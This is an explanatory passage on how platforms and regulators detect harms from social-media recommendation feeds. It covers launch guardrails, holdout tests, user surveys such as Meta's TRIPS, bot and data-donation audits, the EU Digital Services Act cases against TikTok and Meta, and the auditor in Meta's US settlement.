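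The wording matters because a useful warning can prevent the harm it predicts. If the team responds by adding a reporting button and bullying doesn't rise, the original prediction wasn't necessarily wrong, so the team should make a new prediction for the revised plan. It should also avoid choosing only harms that are easy to count. The night-time figures take almost no effort to collect, but the survey in the first row needs at least 5,400 answers from each side to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

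Companies have a reason to prefer vague lists of possible harms. A plaintiff's lawyer could use a dated estimate of a 40 per cent chance of more bullying to show that the company foresaw the harm. But a dated estimate would also show that the company looked for the harm and how likely it seemed at the time, which could protect the team from being judged in hindsight if the estimate was low and honest.

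A team can forecast a harm accurately and still fail to act on it, so it needs to agree on a response in advance. For example, it might agree to return the share weight to zero if reports of mocking clips reach 4 per cent. A product manager is more likely to accept such a rule before launch, when nobody's targets yet depend on the extra traffic.

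## Detecting harmful effects after release

Suppose the video team launches its new ranking, with its written predictions and limit on mocking clips in place. Evidence of harm might first appear in a launch test, a survey, a complaint or the work of someone outside the company. That evidence will change the feed only if it reaches people who have to act on it.

### Tests that can stop a launch

A guardrail metric can stop a harmful change before it reaches most users, but whether it does depends largely on how the company words the rule. In a hypothetical final test before launch, 5,000 teenagers in each group answer a survey. Of those with the old ranking, 3.0 per cent say that someone shared a clip mocking them, compared with 3.5 per cent of those with the new one. With samples of this size, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.2.

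If the company stops only launches that show a statistically significant rise in the measure, this one goes ahead, because the rise could be chance. If it allows only launches where the data exclude a rise of a full point, the team has to survey more people. Requiring proof of harm rewards small tests, since a team that asks fewer teenagers is less likely to find any. Requiring evidence of safety removes that incentive, but it doesn't guarantee a harmless launch. With 20,000 answers from each group and the same percentages, the plausible rise would be about 0.2 to 0.8 points. That is below a full point, so the team could launch, knowing that it would almost certainly increase the number of mocked teenagers.

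The product team sees the result and has to act on it, unless someone can waive the rule. The check is much weaker if the person who can waive it is the manager whose target depends on the launch.

### Long holdouts

A harm that builds up slowly will pass the launch test, but a holdout may catch it later. The video company keeps the old ranking in a few towns. After six months, sharing between midnight and 6 a.m. is 15 per cent higher everywhere else than in those towns.

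By then, the team has launched nine other changes, none of which reached the holdout towns, so the holdout measures the combined effect of all ten. To find the cause, engineers have to withdraw the changes one at a time from small groups of users and see when night-time sharing falls. If two changes do harm only in combination, withdrawing either one will reduce the harm, and the team may blame whichever it withdraws first.

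A harmful change can also look less harmful than it is when the users it harms leave. Suppose 100 of 1,000 teenagers are bullied and 30 of those 100 quit the app. Among the 970 who remain, 70 are bullied, so the rate drops from 10 to 7.2 per cent although nobody has been treated better. The company should therefore try to survey everyone who was using the app at the start, including those who have left.

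Data scientists will see a rise in night-time sharing if they look for it, but nobody has to explain it unless the company has made that part of a team's goals.

### Asking users what happened to them

The company would not learn from daily user counts or watch time that pupils are mocking each other, so it has to ask users. An item-level survey about the clip goes to people who watched it, who may have enjoyed it, and may never reach the pupil in it. A user-level survey, which asks users what has happened to them during the past week, can reach that pupil if they use the app.

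The best-documented example is Meta's "tracking reach of integrity problems survey" (TRIPS), which Cunningham and colleagues describe from internal documents dated 2020. Meta regularly surveyed Facebook and Instagram users to estimate what percentage had encountered each of several problems in the past seven days, including bullying, inflammatory material, impersonation, and links to pages with too many advertisements.

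Platforms also have software that detects harassment, but it can't replace the survey. Software makes mistakes, and even when it applies the company's definition correctly, that definition may differ from the user's. "Nice shoes" may be a compliment from a friend but a threat from someone who has been following the user home. Surveys can also detect changes that a count of offending posts would miss. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent product changes had not made bullying less common, but users reported that it was less severe.

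The difference between counting views and counting people may explain part of a dispute at Meta's trial in Oakland. *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports Arturo Béjar's testimony that internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences at much higher rates than Meta acknowledged publicly. Platforms often publish prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts. In an invented example, prevalence is 0.05 per cent, or one view in 2,000, and each teenager sees 400 videos a day. Teenagers would then see an average of 1.4 rule-breaking videos a week, and if every view is equally likely to be of such a video, about 75 per cent of them would see at least one. A company could truthfully publish the figure of 0.05 per cent while its own survey shows that most teenagers have seen something harmful. The example doesn't show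 which numbers Meta should have published, but it does show that parents can learn very little from prevalence alone about what their children are likely to see.

Outsiders know about Meta's internal survey mainly through leaked documents. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California asks American adults similar questions about many platforms and publishes the answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the centre has replicated many of the platforms' own results, including those on negative experiences with political content. This confirmation is useful because the centre has no product to defend.

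The two surveys' percentages are not directly comparable because the Neely Center asks about the past 28 days. If 5 per cent of users are harassed each week, the 28-day figure is also 5 per cent if they are always the same people, but 18.5 per cent if the victims are picked at random each week. An outside survey also can't show whether a ranking change caused a percentage to rise, since the researchers don't control who gets which feed. The Neely Center publishes its results, but platforms don't have to respond to them.

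### Why narrow questions detect more

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works". The advantage can be large. Suppose, for example, that a change cuts the share of teenagers bullied in a week from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, and that being bullied lowers a teenager's well-being that week by half a standard deviation, a large effect.

A question about bullying measures the effect of the change directly. The company needs about 14,000 answers from each group to have a good chance of detecting it, according to the sample-size formula used earlier. A question about general well-being picks up the effect only in answers from the 1% of teenagers whom the change protected. Their well-being improves by 0.5 standard deviations, so the average improves by 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005 standard deviations, and detecting that takes about 640,000 answers from each group. Exams, quarrels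 at home and poor sleep also affect how teenagers rate their lives, which makes such a small improvement harder to detect.

Narrow survey questions also help the team find what to fix. If more teenagers report unwanted messages from strangers, engineers can look at how the app suggests contacts, whereas a fall in life satisfaction gives them no clear place to start. Some platforms ask questions of intermediate breadth, about a user's last session, when the user next opens the app. YouTube has asked users whether that day's homepage had too many "clickbait" videos or too few new topics, among other complaints.

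A narrow survey covers only the effects its designers chose to ask about. If a new ranking keeps teenagers awake and the survey doesn't ask about sleep, every answer can improve while the teenagers end up worse off. A team can also choose a question to suit a decision it has already made. Cunningham and colleagues point out that platforms can try different wordings until they find an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible way to choose a question, but it makes the answers poor independent evidence that the misinformation measures were right.

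A general well-being survey is therefore still worth running once or twice a year on a very large sample, to check for harms missing from the list.

### The most exposed users

Averaging the answers to even a well-chosen question can hide a video company's worst problem if it affects only one teenager in twenty. To protect the users most exposed to "unhealthy" content, Ashudeep Singh and colleagues at Google proposed in 2021 to measure the average exposure among the top 5 per cent. Investors use a similar measure, called conditional value at risk, to estimate how much they would lose in their worst years.

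Suppose that 950 teenagers see two harmful diet clips a week and 50 see 60. The team has two possible remedies.

| | Average for all 1,000 | Average for the most exposed 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.9 | 60 |
| Remove one clip from everyone's week | 3.9 | 59 |
| Remove 15 clips from each heavy viewer's week | 4.15 | 45 |

A team that judges remedies by average exposure across all viewers will remove one clip from everyone's feed, which barely reduces the heaviest viewers' exposure. Concentrating on heavy viewers is the better choice if the team judges remedies by their effect on the most exposed 5 per cent.

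Singh and colleagues tested their method on simulated film viewers. It reduced exposure among the worst-affected viewers with little loss of satisfaction, but the simulation doesn't show how real users would respond.

A company that adopts such a measure should compare the heaviest viewers in the test group with the heaviest viewers in the comparison group over the same weeks. If it picks the 50 heaviest viewers in March and checks them again in April, their exposure will probably have dropped even if the company changed nothing, because March was unusual for some of them. The most exposed users are also not always the most vulnerable. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may be harmed by five clips, which is too few to put them in the top 5 per cent.

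### Complaints and incident review

Users will complain to the company about some harms that no survey covers. Such complaints are rare but useful. In 2022, a Facebook analysis found that people gave negative reactions about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. Facebook built a model to predict dislikes from signals such as taps on the X in the corner of a post. Cunningham and colleagues report that using the model in ranking increased the "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3 per cent and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent.

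Complaints are much less reliable as a count of harm. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold through measures such as making them easier to find. If the video company moves its report button from a menu to the screen, reports may jump even if the feed hasn't changed. Some users also report posts to silence the people who wrote them, so platforms limit the weight of such signals or give less weight to those from users who have misused them.

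One complaint can reveal how a harm happens. Suppose a mother writes that her son's whole school has seen a clip of him crying. In an incident review, an engineer uses the logs to trace how it spread. She finds that the share term in the ranking formula moved the clip up for pupils at that school, who sent it on. Two people reported it within minutes, but their reports went unreviewed for nine hours because the queue put clips with the most reports first. The company could now review clips sooner when they are spreading quickly within one school.

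No A/B test would have found the fault in the queue, because both groups had the same queue. The review can't show how many other pupils the fault affected, but the engineer can search the logs for clips with the same pattern. The review is possible only if the company kept the logs and the version of the ranking function that was running that night. Customer service sees the complaint first but seldom has power over ranking, so the review needs an owner who does, and a deadline for that person to fix the fault or explain why not.

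### Test accounts

Outside researchers can't see how real users behave on a platform unless the company shares its data, so many of them study feeds with automated accounts. A researcher might register an account as a 13-year-old girl, program it to linger on every diet video, and count how many more appear. This can prove that the feed can serve one diet video after another to a child's account, but it doesn't show how many real children behave like the automated account or what they would have watched with a different system.

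Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues addressed the missing comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). Their bots first watched the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube would form the same profile of each bot's tastes. One bot then continued with the person's real history, while the others followed a fixed rule, such as always playing a recommended video. Comparing what the bots watched from then on separates what the person chose from what the system would have supplied.

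On average, the bots that relied entirely on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people did. The gap was largest for the people who watched the most partisan content. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, though the homepage changed more slowly.

This is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations were pulling the average viewer towards political extremes at the time of the study. It is compatible with earlier audits in which partisan accounts mostly got recommendations for videos from their own side. If a partisan viewer would choose 40 partisan videos out of 100 and the system would recommend 30, the recommendations are tailored to the viewer but less partisan than the viewer's own choices.

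The result doesn't extend to diet videos, children or other platforms. It also describes YouTube after the company changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, so it provides little evidence about the years when people first became alarmed. Bots also aren't influenced by what they watch. If recommendations had slowly changed a person's tastes before the study, the bot would have copied the changed tastes, and the researchers would have counted them as the person's own.

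### Donated data

Real users can provide data that bots cannot. European law entitles users to a copy of the data a platform holds about them, and some share it with researchers. Savvas Zannettou and colleagues collected the histories of 347 TikTok users this way, covering 9.2 million recommended videos. They reported in 2024 that users spent more time per day on the app the longer they had been using it, while their attention to the videos stayed about the same.

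In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, longer sessions can mean either that content is better or that it is harder to leave. Donated viewing histories can't show which, because they have no comparison group and people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. For example, someone ashamed of what they watch is unlikely to share it with researchers. The histories do record what the feed showed real people over months, which neither a test account nor a survey can do.

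Both methods produce public results that no platform has to act on. Their influence comes through newspapers, courts and regulators.

### Audits that involve users

Companies can also recruit users to look for faults. Deng, Shen and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies who had tried this, and worked with them to design better audits (*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, 2023). The practitioners wanted to learn how users experienced faults and to find problems their teams had overlooked. They also wanted evidence they could use to argue for fairness work inside the company, which suggests that some expected resistance.

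Practitioners struggled to recruit people with the relevant background for audits and to give them a reason to take part. They also found it hard to guide participants, who may not know what to look for without instructions but may look only where the company has already looked if the instructions are detailed.

Combining reviewers' answers by majority vote can also hide the bias that an audit is meant to find. Suppose 100 people review a joke that a video feed recommends, and eight of them belong to the group it insults. All eight recognise an old slur, and everyone else sees nothing wrong. The vote is 92 to 8 in favour of the joke. A company that reported each group's answers separately would see that everyone in the insulted group had objected.

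Practitioners also mentioned organisational obstacles, namely bad publicity, privacy and legal worries, and a profit motive that worked against protecting marginalised groups. If a company invites users to find faults, the press may report them before the company has fixed them. Deng and colleagues studied AI products in general, so recommendation teams may face other difficulties. For instance, feeds are harder to inspect than a chatbot because each user sees only their own.

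In these audits, the company usually sees the results first and decides what to do with them. Users can also organise without the company's invitation. In 2021, the Mozilla Foundation published reports from volunteers who had flagged 3,362 YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended 71 per cent of them. Recommended videos may still have been no worse than the rest, because YouTube had said a few years earlier that recommendations accounted for more than 70 per cent of viewing time. Mozilla's better evidence was that volunteers were 40 per cent more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for.

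### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union has turned several of these voluntary checks into legal duties. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) sets extra rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | Main duty | Who sees the result | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34, risk assessment | Assess risks from the service's design, including its recommendation system, every year and before launching features likely to affect them critically | The European Commission and national regulators; later the public, in an edited version | The platform |
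| 35, mitigation | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | The same | The platform |
| 37, independent audit | Pay an outside auditor to check compliance every year | The platform first, then regulators; later the public, in an edited version | The platform, which has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify refusing |
| 40, data access | Give data to regulators and to researchers whom a national regulator has approved | Regulators and researchers, who must publish their findings free of charge | Nobody, unless a regulator takes up the findings |

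The risks in Article 34 include harm to minors, to public health and to people's physical and mental well-being. A regulator can act if the platform failed to assess these risks properly or did too little about them, even without proof that infinite scroll made a particular child depressed. This avoids much of the argument about causes that dominated the American trials, but a platform could spend money on compliance without making anyone better off.

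In April 2024, TikTok released a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without giving the European Commission the risk assessment required before a launch. The Commission opened a case, and by August TikTok had made a binding promise to withdraw the rewards from the EU.

An auditor under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act must be independent, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor, and there are few agreed standards for judging whether a measure is "effective". A negative opinion requires the platform to respond by a deadline and gives the European Commission a reason to investigate, but it is not itself a penalty.

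Article 40 could eventually be the most useful of the four for studying unintended effects. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request non-public data, and the Commission's rules give A/B test results as an example. Researchers could then read the results of experiments that previously became public only through leaks and lawsuits, though they still couldn't require a company to run new ones. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

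### The Commission's addictive-design cases

The Commission has since used the DSA against the designs of the largest feeds.

| Date in 2026 | Service | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | "Addictive" features, including infinite scroll and autoplay |
| 24 July | TikTok | Safety of minors' accounts |
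| 6 November | TikTok | The "rabbit hole effect" of the For You feed |

The February case against TikTok shows how the articles work together. The European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its addictive design could harm users' physical and mental well-being (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission also judged the time-management tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, and the parental controls ineffective because parents need time and skill to set them up. It wants TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen breaks and adapt the recommendation system.

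Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". TikTok could measure how well a time-management tool works by giving it to a random half of its users and comparing how long each half stays on the app. If it has run such a test, publishing the results would be a better answer than a denial.

In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Meta. According to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026), the company must change key features or face a fine that could run into billions of euros. *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists infinite scroll and autoplay among the features concerned. Two weeks later, the Commission objected that minors on TikTok can make their accounts public (European Commission, *Commission preliminary finds TikTok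 in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026). The For You feed can then recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user.

In the latest step, on 6 November, the Commission told TikTok to change its For You feed because the feed risked exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok called these findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). A rabbit hole here is a run of recommendations that leads someone who has watched a little harmful content to more and more of it.

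A preliminary finding is an accusation based on an investigation, and the company can still rebut it. IT-Online says that TikTok may examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, while the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

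Regulatory enforcement is a large threat to platforms, but a slow one. The European Commission opened its TikTok investigation on 19 February 2024 and took almost two years to reach its preliminary view on addictive design. A platform can change its ranking many times in that time, so the regulator may be judging a feed that no longer exists. Children who were 13 when the investigation opened were about 15 when the Commission reached that view.

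### The auditor in Meta's settlement

Meta's settlement with the American states moves faster because Meta agreed to the changes, which California's Attorney General says it will make within months. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, describes the auditor as key to enforcing the settlement and reports that New Mexico did not get one from its court order.

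According to Bansal and Hendrix, a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices chooses the auditor together with Meta, so either the committee or Meta can block a candidate. The auditor gets access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, and can take concerns straight to the committee. If the auditor finds a "material weakness", Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but other recommendations are not binding. EPIC, an American privacy group, reports in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that the audits run for five years.

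This gives the auditor far better access than any outside researcher has had. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Parents would then be unable to judge for themselves how safe the platform is.

The settlement also requires Meta to block notifications by default for under-18s from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during the school day. If rival platforms accept similar terms, Meta must reduce the default daily limit from two hours to one and extend the night-time block on the app itself to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

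EPIC calls the commitments an improvement, but objects that many of them overlap with what Meta already claims to offer through its teen accounts and parental controls. This criticism is fair for some features, including hidden like counts, which Instagram has offered for years. But EPIC underrates the difference between an option and a default. When Instagram let users choose whether to hide like counts, fewer than 1 per cent did. Under the settlement, only a parent can lift the time limit. EPIC does see value in an enforceable minimum.

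The Meta settlement lets teenagers choose a feed that isn't personalised, but they get the personalised one unless they or a parent change it, and evidence on defaults suggests that few will. In 2022, between 1 and 10 per cent of Twitter users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University calls the provision "a major missed opportunity" in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026). She notes that it covers only the home feed, and that the alternative is a chronological feed, which many users dislike and which may not serve them better. She would have let users choose the subjects and people they want to see. Jennifer King of Stanford University says the settlement doesn't cover infinite scroll, which the Commission wants TikTok to disable.

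Some terms also measure effort more than results. Meta must respond to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. If 50 people have seen a mocking clip when the victim reports it, and the number doubles every hour, nearly 3,200 will have seen it by the time a moderator responds just within the limit. Meta could meet the target with responses this late, or with quick responses that were wrong.

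Béjar wants "effectiveness obligations" instead, which would require Meta to show that fewer young people are harmed. He says an independent body must measure the harm by counting what young people experience. An auditor with access to Meta's users could do this with a weekly survey like TRIPS, whose questions Meta wrote years ago.
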